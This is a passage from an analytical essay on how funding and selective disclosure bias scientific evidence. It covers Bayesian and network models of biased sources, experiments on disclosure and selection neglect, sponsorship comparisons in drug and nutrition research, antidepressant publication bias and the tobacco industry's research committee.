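| "Safe" | 4.5 to 1 for safety | 1.4 to 1 for safety |
| "Harmful" | 8 to 1 for harm | 30 to 1 for harm |

The biased scientist's reassurance is nearly worthless as evidence, but a warning from the same person is stronger evidence than a warning from a reliable one. A reader who discounted everything from this scientist by the same percentage would therefore give the warning far too little weight.

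Roger Winkle's report warning about encainide deserved more attention than the same warning from a long-standing critic like Bernard Lown, because Winkle had been hopeful about antiarrhythmic drugs and had contracts with the companies that made them.

However, the biased scientist's warning carries extra weight only because this scientist almost never raises a false alarm, here 1% of the time. If that rate were 5%, the warning's weight would be just 6 to 1, less than that of the reliable scientist's warning.

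A warning should also change what the reader thinks of the person giving it. If the product has an even chance of being safe and the scientist has an even chance of being biased, a report of harm raises the chance that the scientist is reliable from 50% to about 74%. Landes and Osimani found that repeated unwelcome reports from one scientist can do more to reduce suspicion of bias than the same number spread across several scientists. Suppose each scientist has a two-thirds chance of being biased, and a reliable one is ten times as likely as a biased one to give an unwelcome report. Two unwelcome reports from the same scientist leave about a 2% chance that this scientist is biased, while one report each from two scientists leaves about a 3% chance that both are.

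A company that understood that readers trust admissions against interest could make small ones to sound trustworthy about larger matters. It can also be hard to tell what a source's interest is. A tobacco company that admitted the dangers of old cigarettes while selling filtered ones, for example, would not have been speaking against its interest.

### Communities that learn whom to trust

Readers usually have to work out who is biased as they go along, and they influence each other's judgments. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) studied this with a network model of doctors and a drug company that never changes its position.

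Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomized trials with more than 2,000 women had found no benefit, and the largest found more miscarriages among the women who took it. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. Many relied on a free reference book with entries supplied by the manufacturers, which included no evidence against the drug until 1969.

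In the model, the company tests only its own drug, which is slightly worse than the alternative, and its results exaggerate the drug's success rate by a fixed amount. If the doctors have to take these results at face value, they never settle permanently on the better drug. Whenever they all adopt it, the company becomes the only source of new data on its own drug, and eventually some doctor switches back. Six doctors in a wheel network used the better drug 42% of the time in the second half of a 2,000-round run, while six in a complete network used it 63% of the time. This reverses the Zollman effect, because doctors with more links benefit from each other's work debunking the company's results, which isolated doctors have to repeat.

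Holman and Bruner then let the doctors decide whom to listen to. Each doctor compares every source's results with their own expectations. If the usual statistical test shows that the gap could be due to chance, the doctor gives the source more weight in future, and otherwise less. When the success rates were 51% and 50% and the company added eight percentage points, doctors who could not adjust their trust almost never came to prescribe the better drug. Doctors who could adjust it prescribed the better drug 80% of the time. Often every doctor ended up ignoring the company.

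Larger exaggerations did less harm because they were easier to notice. By a rough calculation, if a doctor expects a 50% success rate, an eight-point exaggeration typically fails the test only when the study has about 150 patients, and a three-point exaggeration only when it has about 1,070. A company that exaggerates slightly can therefore pass the test for a long time. It can also keep the trust of doctors who have already accepted its figures, since its next results will look normal to them.

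Learning whom to trust can also backfire. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) modelled honest scientists who see all of each other's results but trust a colleague less the more that colleague's credence differs from their own. They compare this to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors on each side regard the other side's evidence as quackery or the product of industry influence.

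When a colleague reports a result E, the scientist is not sure that E really happened. The new credence in the hypothesis H is an average of what it would be with E and without it:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

Here q is how far the scientist believes the report, which depends on d, the distance between the two credences, and m, a number for how quickly distrust grows:

q = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)).

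If d is 0, q is 1 and the scientist accepts the report completely. Once d × m reaches 1, q equals P(E), the probability the scientist gave E beforehand, so the report has no effect.

In one example, two scientists start with credences of 0.6 and 0.3 that a new treatment is better. The more hopeful one tests it on ten patients, gets seven successes, and moves to 0.88. The sceptic only partly trusts the report and moves to 0.45, whereas full trust would have led to about 0.68. The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the sceptic will trust the next report even less, although it is just as honest.

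Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in lasting polarization, with some scientists almost certain of the truth and others who could no longer be persuaded of it. In 40% of runs everyone agreed on the truth, and in 10% everyone agreed on the error. The shares depend on the settings, but more distrust led to more polarization and more false beliefs. Polarization lasted only when the distrust parameter m was above 1, so that some scientists ignored others completely. At m = 1 everyone eventually agreed, but it took two or three times as long as with full trust.

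The two models are compatible. Holman and Bruner's doctors judge a source by its results, and one of the sources really is biased, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists judge a source by its opinions, and none of the sources is biased. But both rules compare the source with the reader's own beliefs, so both can keep a reader from correcting mistakes. As a safer rule, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from those of most other sources. This takes more work and assumes that most of the other sources are sound.

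### Why industrial selection needs a different correction

The assumption that funding biases research by distorting individual studies fails when a company has been choosing which scientists to fund. Joel Morganroth, for example, judged antiarrhythmic drugs the same way with industry money as without it, so a reader would be right to conclude that the money didn't distort any one of his studies. But the money changed how many studies of that kind were done.

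In the earlier illustration of Holman and Bruner's funding model, discounting funded trials corrects little of the error. After three turnovers of the community, the pooled trials give the drug a success rate of 50.4%, when the true rate is 45%. Halving the weight of every funded trial lowers the figure only to 49.8%. Counting each scientist once, however many trials they ran, gives about the same figure, because by then 83% of the scientists use methods that qualify for funding.

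A reader can recover the true rate, about 45%, by weighting the methods as they stood before the company arrived, when 27% of scientists used methods that favoured the drug. This weighting does not depend on who paid for a trial, so it treats unfunded scientists who have inherited a favourable method the same as funded ones.

A real reader would have to know or guess what the field would have looked like without the funder's money. In cardiology, that meant asking why so many studies measured heartbeats and so few measured deaths. Asking this might have led a careful reader to doubt the drugs, but to show that they killed people, someone had to fund a trial that counted deaths.

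## Experiments on how people read evidence from interested sources

To correct for an interested source, a reader has to notice that someone had a stake in the evidence and then work out what is missing. Experimenters have tested both steps. Some gave doctors summaries of drug trials and varied the stated funder. Others had volunteers play games for money, where another player or a computer chose what evidence they saw.

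### Doctors who learn who paid for a trial

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists three abstracts each, describing trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each abstract listed a large drug company, the NIH or no one as the funder (The Incidental Economist, *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*). The trials also had high, medium or low rigour, and each physician saw all three funding conditions and all three levels of rigour.

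The physicians could tell strong trials from weak ones. But when trials were equally rigorous, they found the company-funded ones less credible, and they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the NIH had. They discounted even large, well-designed trials if a company had funded them. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought rigour should matter more than funding.

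The physicians may have had good reason to trust industry-funded trials less. The Incidental Economist points out that readers can't see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting, so some discount may be rational if these problems are more common in industry research. That applies to rigorous trials too, since good methods don't reveal what a company left unpublished. The experiment can't show how large the discount should be, because the drugs were imaginary and there was no right answer to compare the physicians' judgments with.

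Doctors also might not behave this way outside an experiment. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Two later experiments hid their purpose, and neither found the effect.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, took 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. They asked 354 French general practitioners to read one each and rate their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Naming the funder changed the average rating by +0.2 points. Naming both the funder and the authors' financial ties changed it by −0.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to +0.4). The study was large enough to detect only a big effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. The doctors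 may also have assumed that a company had paid for a favourable drug trial even when the abstract didn't mention it.

In a Dutch study, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) surveyed 395 psychiatrists about an abstract for an invented antipsychotic. On a ten-point scale, credibility averaged 4.64 when the abstract disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't. The confidence interval makes it unlikely that disclosure lowered credibility by more than about half a point.

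When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence study results, these psychiatrists gave an average agreement of 8.0 out of 10, but they didn't apply this general belief to the abstract in front of them. One possible reason is that each of them read a single abstract, as the French doctors did, whereas Kesselheim's physicians could compare three with different funders.

The psychiatrists trusted favourable results less, rating them 4.29 for credibility compared with 5.10 for unfavourable ones. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists were allowing for publication bias. But the favourable abstract also reported far fewer side effects, so the drug may have looked too good to be true. The gap was about the same whether or not the abstract named a company, whereas a reader who reasoned as in Landes and Osimani's model would have distrusted favourable results more when they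 came from a company with a drug to sell.

### Failing to read silence as bad news

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a simple game to test the unravelling argument, which predicts that hiding evidence will fail because the audience assumes the worst. A sender sees a secret number and either reveals it or says nothing, and a receiver then guesses it. The sender earns more when the guess is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate.

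Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so withholding unfavourable numbers was a sensible response. A company with bad results could likewise withhold them because it expects readers not to be suspicious enough.

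*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports another laboratory experiment, in which senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Senders with two disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected that revealing only one would look suspicious. But receivers were no more sceptical when senders had two attributes to disclose than when they had one.

### Evidence that never comes to mind

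Receivers in these games might be misjudging the sender's motives. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke 2020) removed that possibility by replacing the sender with a computer that followed a rule disclosed to participants. Participants in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Everyone had to pass a test on the rule before starting.

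In one task, a participant who guessed "above 100" would see 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so they were worth 70 each on average, and the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

A naive reader who ignored the missing numbers and averaged the visible ones would estimate 130. The 74 participants in this condition gave an average estimate of about 119. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, with a 70 in place of each missing one, and their estimates averaged almost exactly 110. Across all eight tasks, hiding the numbers shifted estimates roughly halfway from the correct answer to the naive one.

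This average combines people who responded very differently. Of the 224 participants across three versions of the task, about a third usually gave roughly the correct answer, and 51 simply averaged what they could see. Those 51 behaved like the policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist model, who treat a filtered sample as a random one. Enke's results suggest that this assumption, which looked like the weakest part of the model, describes a sizeable minority of people even when they know exactly how the filter works.

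Enke also investigated why people made the mistake. Many still averaged only the visible numbers when the computer hid numbers at random, which suggests that the difficulty didn't lie in correcting for a biased filter. A more awkward set of numbers also made neglect worse, even though the missing number was just as easy to infer. The best explanation is that many participants never thought about the missing numbers. A short on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they couldn't see cut neglect by about half.

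One group did six practice tasks with feedback, learning the true average after each round, but then made errors as large as everyone else's. Jin and colleagues' receivers did improve with repeated feedback, perhaps because their game had only one hidden number, which made the lesson easier to see. Readers of real research get very little feedback of either kind, since doctors seldom find out what an unpublished trial showed.

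People also neglect selection when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong neglect of selection in a game where people could learn from the outcomes of others' investments. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because their results are a less typical sample.

### Choosing the best evidence from a large pool

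A company with many studies can look open by publishing a few real successes instead of staying silent. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) separated such selection from plain concealment in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

In one experiment, a sender saw the colour of an urn, which was equally likely to be red or yellow, and some lettered balls drawn from it. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. The sender could show the receiver at most one ball in some versions and at most three in others. The sender earned more when the receiver was more confident that the urn was red. Everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

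To see why that number matters, suppose the sender may show one ball and always shows the best one, and the receiver sees an A.

| Balls the sender can choose from | Chance that the urn is red |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 50% |

A sender with 50 balls almost always has an A to show, whatever the colour of the urn, so an A provides almost no evidence about the colour.

Senders mostly behaved as this reasoning predicts. When they had only one ball, they showed it 66% of the time. When they had 10 or 50, they always showed one, usually a good one. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, so they understood the direction of the effect. But they were too optimistic in every version, and they made errors of similar size whether the sender had hidden evidence or selected it. Selection misled receivers more overall because senders selected evidence far more often than they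 hid it.

This is a problem for laws that require disclosure. When the pool was large, senders already showed their full quota of balls, so requiring them to do so would have changed almost nothing. Similarly, requiring a company to publish three studies would achieve little if the company could choose them from fifty.

A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people. Their restraint made the messages more informative than the theory predicts. These students were reluctant to mislead a stranger for a few dollars, but it is hard to know whether people working in marketing would be.

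### Evaluators who accept a hand-picked test site

In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) tested a simplified version of Di Tillio and colleagues' model, in which a researcher may know which site will give a good result. The game, as described in a 2019 version of the paper, uses two bins of 50 balls, and each bin is all red or all blue with equal chance. A project is worth one point for every red ball in the two bins. The researcher picks one bin to open, and the evaluator either approves the project or keeps a fixed sum. The researcher gains only from approval. In half the rounds, the researcher secretly learns the colour of one bin before choosing.

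If the bin is red, the project is worth 75 points on average after a blind pick but only about 67 after an informed one. An evaluator who would give up 70 points by approving should therefore approve only after the blind pick. If the bin is blue, the project is worth an average of 25 points after a blind pick and 0 after an informed one.

One group of 18 evaluators faced human researchers, and another 18 faced a computer that always used its inside knowledge. In 84% of cases, the human researchers made the choice that theory predicts. The table shows how often evaluators approved.

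| Cost of approving | Bin opened | How the researcher picked it | Correct choice | Approvals, human researcher | Approvals, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Red | Blindly | Approve | 51% | 65% |
| 70 | Red | With inside knowledge | Reject | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | Blue | Blindly | Approve | 60% | 88% |
| 10 | Blue | With inside knowledge | Reject | 43% | 37% |

When the cost was high, evaluators facing human researchers barely distinguished honest evidence from hand-picked evidence, rejecting too much of the honest evidence and accepting too much of the hand-picked evidence. Evaluators facing the computer adjusted more, which suggests that uncertainty about how the researcher would behave explains some of the errors. The comparison between the groups is rough because so few people took part.

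At the high cost, researchers' chance of approval rose from about 29% to 34% when they had inside knowledge. The theory predicted that inside knowledge would hurt them, because evaluators would stop believing any result. Across both groups, evaluators averaged about 68 points in those rounds, but would have earned 70 by rejecting every project. At the two lower costs, evaluators did better when researchers had inside knowledge, as the theory predicts.

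### When an adviser admits a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change how the conflicted person behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. Volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with worse estimates and less money.

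Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure may make advisers feel morally free to exaggerate, because the listener has been warned. If so, a funding statement could weaken the kind of restraint that some of Farina and colleagues' senders showed. But a scientist reporting genuine data has less freedom than the advisers in the coin experiment, who could invent any figure and had no reputation to lose.

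### From short tasks to a whole literature

People in these experiments discounted evidence too little when someone had filtered it, and this result holds across quite different games. There is weaker support for the claim that people discount too crudely when they know who funded the research. That claim rests mainly on Kesselheim and colleagues' finding that physicians discounted rigorous trials too, and two experiments with less obvious aims found no clear discount.

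A reader of drug research rarely knows how many studies a company ran, which should make correct inference harder than it was for most of these volunteers. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers, and Farina and colleagues told receivers the size of the pool so that any error would come from poor reasoning about selection. However, not knowing the number of studies might also make some readers more suspicious.

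The volunteers had little at stake and little time: Farina and colleagues' sessions lasted about 75 minutes and paid around $30. The doctors were experts, but they read only one to three abstracts and could not search a trial registry, ask a colleague or compare a company's results with independent ones, all of which a drug regulator can do. None of these experiments used AI research, and doctors have heard far more argument about drug company money than most readers of AI research have about its funders.

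A line naming the funder had no detectable effect on the French and Dutch doctors, while a line reminding Enke's participants about the missing numbers removed about half of their error. This may be the most useful comparison, although the tasks and the people were too different for a direct test. An obvious next step, which none of these studies tried, is to give doctors an abstract that states how many other trials the company ran.

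## Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies

The physicians in Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment read about invented drugs, so nobody could say how much they should have discounted the company-funded trials. With real research, this can be checked by collecting studies of a class of products, sorting them by funder and counting how often the studies in each group favour the product. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, hundreds of studies of industry's influence on medical research have appeared since the mid-1990s.

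### Drugs and medical devices

The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review pooled results from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the other studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. An earlier version of the review, with 48 papers, put the ratio for efficacy results at 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

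The sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the standard checks for bias. They randomized patients and kept track of them equally well, and they were more often properly blinded, meaning that people in the trial didn't know who was getting which treatment. A reader who ignored the funder and judged each study by its methods, as Conrad and Becker recommend, would find few faults. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often (a ratio of 0.83), so a reader can avoid some of the bias by reading the results and skipping the conclusions.

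Much less is known about harms. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on safety. The ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report such results almost three times as often as other studies, or considerably less often. This gap matters because the disputes over tobacco and the antiarrhythmic drugs were about harm.

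### Passive smoking and food

The most extreme gap comes from reviews of the literature. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The reviews' topic, year and peer review status did not explain the difference. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero describes the industry's reviews as almost 90 times more likely to reach this conclusion. That figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages, 94% and 13%, is about 7. (The same workshop report says that sponsored drug studies are "30 times" more likely to report significant efficacy, where Lundh and colleagues found about 30% more likely.)

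Reviewers of the same question can all read the same published studies, so differences in what the industry studied can't easily explain a gap this large. Drug reviews show a milder version of this gap. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that industry-supported reviews had worse methods on average, whereas the sponsored trials in Lundh and colleagues' comparison did not. Its discussion also cites an earlier comparison of reviews closely matched for drug and disease, in which industry-supported reviews were significantly more likely to recommend the drug without reservation.

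The evidence on food is weaker. Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, went through 775 reports and found 12 that made a usable comparison. In the eight that compared conclusions, covering 340 studies, sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.72, which just includes no difference. Two reports found no link between sponsorship and whether results were statistically significant. Another found that industry-sponsored studies reported smaller harmful effects of soft drinks on body weight and energy intake.

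Chartres and colleagues wrote that their findings "suggest but do not establish" a link between sponsorship and favourable conclusions. Aaron Carroll wrote in The Incidental Economist's *It's the systematic review everyone who writes about food has been waiting for* that he would have summarized the same results as showing no significant relationship. Both descriptions are accurate, but the estimate of 1.31 is almost the same as the 1.34 for drugs and devices. There are too few food studies to estimate the ratio precisely, so the results don't show that food companies have less influence than drug and device companies.

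Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* covers ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. About 56% of articles with food industry involvement had findings favourable to the industry, compared with 10% of a random sample of other articles. But the random sample may include many articles on questions where no company had anything to gain, so the two groups may not be comparable. On dairy research, Bero told the National Academies workshop that industry-sponsored studies had found larger benefits, while *Effects of Dairy Intake on Markers of Cardiometabolic Health in Adults* cites a systematic review that found no clear link between industry ties and favourable results.

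Sorting studies by funder is also difficult. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* examined 500 studies of meat and health. About 16% declared a tie to the meat industry, and for another 20% it was impossible to tell whether there was one. If researchers count some industry-funded studies as independent, they will tend to underestimate the gap between sponsored and independent studies.

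### Four ways to get the same gap

Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results. A difference in averages can't show that by itself. Suppose that half of independent studies favour a product and 64% of a company's published studies do. The company could have reached 64% in any of these ways:

- It tests better products, which really do succeed more often.
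- It compares its products with weaker alternatives.
- It runs 100 studies, of which 50 are favourable, and leaves 22 of the 50 unfavourable ones unpublished.
- It publishes everything, but hires investigators whose honest methods give favourable results 64% of the time.

If sponsored studies report more favorable results because companies test better products, nobody has been misled. Another possible explanation is weak comparisons, which are common and which a careful reader can spot. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. The remaining two explanations for the favorable results are biased production and industrial selection.

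### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

Unpublished trials are normally impossible to count, but drug regulators have a list of trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application and say in advance how it will analyse the data. It must then report the results, so the FDA's files include trials that failed.

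*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles reporting those trials. (Nissen and colleagues took their example of missing negative results from these trials.) Journals published all but one of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and 3 were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

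The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than in the FDA's files. The average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the files. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving out the other trials added roughly 0.06, and the way the articles presented the published ones added roughly 0.04. Eleven trials appeared as successes even though their main planned result was not significant. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to other results. Such reporting goes further than biased production in Weatherall and colleagues' model, where the company reports fully on every study it publishes.

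When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs still beat the placebo, so the published results exaggerated a real benefit. Companies had sponsored all 74 trials, so there were no independent trials to compare them with. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the failed trials or the journals had rejected them.

A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Half of the trials were again positive, and all of those were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the analysis included only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The improvement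 varied by drug, but for two of the four, the journals and the FDA's files agreed almost exactly. All five negative trials of a third, vilazodone, were missing from the journals, and its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues think that registration rules played a major part in the improvement, but say that it might have happened without them.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

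Comparing trials that test the same drugs against each other but have sponsors with different interests can help show the effect of sponsorship itself. Such trials are quite common in psychiatry. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, a rival to Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one out of three trials with other funding.

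*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) systematically compares drugs' results in trials with and without their makers' involvement, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In trials involving its maker, for example, paroxetine helped 47% of patients and the placebo helped 31%, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, paroxetine helped 25% and the placebo helped 23%, a difference of 2 points. Across all the drug pairs, a drug did better by 0.17 standard deviations when its maker was a sponsor, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35 that a drug had over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial.

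Because each comparison uses the same pair of drugs, this gap can't come from companies testing better drugs or comparing them with weaker ones. Oostrom found that companies do both, so those choices help explain the gap in simpler comparisons like the ones Lundh and colleagues pooled.

Companies running better trials is also an unlikely explanation for the gap. When Oostrom looked only at pairs of drugs where every trial had industry funding, the gap grew to 0.25. Drugs tended to do better in trials their own makers paid for, and two rival companies can't both be right about whose drug is better.

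Sponsors might also get better results by choosing doses or patients that suit their drugs. Allowing for dose, trial length, number of patients, and the patients' age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate barely changed the result (0.16 instead of 0.17). In a separate test, these characteristics explained about 4% of the gap, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so these characteristics could still matter a good deal. Oostrom also had no data on some features of design, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

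Oostrom also had results from 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored drugs, a result better by one standard deviation was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. Among unsponsored drugs, the difference was 3 points, which could be chance. This bears on a question Turner and colleagues could not settle, whether disappointing results went unpublished because of journals or sponsors. If journals' dislike of such results were the only cause, it should have affected both groups about equally. It seems more likely that sponsors were withholding results. Bero describes internal documents in which one drug company planned to publish results only if they showed a significant benefit.

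How much of the gap this explains depends on how many trials are still missing.

| Assumption about missing trials | Share of the gap explained | Gap left over (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 77 known unpublished trials exist | about 20% | 0.14 |
| Each of those 77 stands for four such trials | about 50% | 0.09 |
| Every trial in the sample, published or not, stands for four | about 90% | 0.02 |

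The factor of four comes from a registry. Oostrom's sample had results for 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. But to reach 90%, Oostrom had to assume that the same share was missing in earlier decades and that the missing trials resembled the 77 known ones, each of which then counts 19 times. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise and warns of large standard errors. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the gap. I would say it explains a substantial part, because "most" depends on assumptions about unseen trials.

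The gap also shrinks to 0.10 when larger trials get more weight. That fits the propagandist model, in which small studies give a company more lucky results to choose from. The gap comes mainly from antidepressant trials. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in the trials available.

### What a gap says about the models

Biased production and industrial selection would both lead to favourable results in trials with no visible flaws. Oostrom's data directly support biased production but provide little evidence about selection, because the comparison doesn't hold the investigators fixed. Some of the sponsorship effect that publication doesn't explain could come from selection, but it could also come from noise, unmeasured features of design or manipulated data.

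The size of the gap between funded and unfunded studies is also a poor measure of how far a field has gone wrong. In the earlier illustration of Holman and Bruner's model, the gap between funded and unfunded scientists' trials stays at about 8 points through three turnovers of the community, while the error in the pooled data grows from 1.6 points to 5.4. In cardiology, the gap may even have narrowed as the error grew, because researchers without industry money also adopted arrhythmia suppression as their measure. A comparison of funded and unfunded trials in 1986 might have found similar results in both.

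Selective sharing would not create a gap between the results of sponsored and independent studies, because the studies being shared are independent. Industrial distraction need not create one either, since it influences which questions get studied. To detect it, researchers have to compare the studies' topics instead of their results.

*Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 articles on how sponsors influence research topics. Nineteen showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Drug and device companies fund work on products that could earn a lot. Food companies fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to products and advertise, more than studies of whole diets. Fabbri and colleagues also tried to analyse the projects that food companies fund,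 but only Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science disclosed enough detail. About 40% of those projects concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. These two funders were unusually open, so their projects are weak evidence about the whole industry.

Sponsors' preference for their own products can skew a field, though it is unsurprising and some of the resulting research is useful. Bero gives the example of gambling companies, which tend to fund research on the psychological and genetic traits of people who become addicted. Even if independent scientists repeated those studies and got the same results, the literature would contain more about gamblers' genes, and less about the design of the games, than it would without the companies' money.

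## What company archives show: tobacco, lead, sugar and fossil fuels

A company's internal documents sometimes reveal selective sharing and industrial distraction that comparisons of sponsored and independent studies can miss, because the documents may record why executives paid for research and how they meant to use it. The tobacco collection is by far the largest, with tens of millions of pages that companies had to hand over in lawsuits.

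### The tobacco industry's research committee

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the tobacco industry panicked after newspapers reported the result.

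On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped them plan a response. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes two of the firm's memos. According to the first, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In the second, written nine days later, the firm called the link between cigarettes and cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

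Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. They announced it in 448 newspapers with a full-page advertisement, the committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). According to *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005), government lawyers later built a fraud case around two of the advertisement's messages, that there was too little evidence that smoking caused any disease and that the industry would pay for independent research on the question and disclose the results.

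The committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished scientist. He had founded the laboratory that became the world's largest supplier of research mice, and had spent 16 years running the organisation that is now the American Cancer Society, according to *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. McAllister spent 21 years at the council and testified for the companies. Little believed that cancer was mainly hereditary, according to Shortform's *The Tobacco Industry*, a book summary. The tobacco companies had found an expert whose existing views suited them, as did the drug companies that later backed Joel Morganroth.

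In 1954 almost 200,000 policy makers, journalists and doctors received the committee's pamphlet *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*. It emphasised research favourable to the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this practice as selective sharing. O'Connor says in Nautilus' *Why Misinformation Is About Who You Trust, Not What You Think* that independent scientists had published a number of studies in which mice painted with tar did not get cancer, and that the industry collected and circulated them.

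From the late 1950s to the end of the 1960s, the tobacco industry's trade association sent a free magazine to tens of thousands of doctors and dentists. TobaccoTactics' *Targeting Health Professionals* quotes a Hill & Knowlton memo on how to choose the magazine's stories. According to the memo, the best stories cast doubt on whether smoking caused disease, and their headlines should emphasize "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!"

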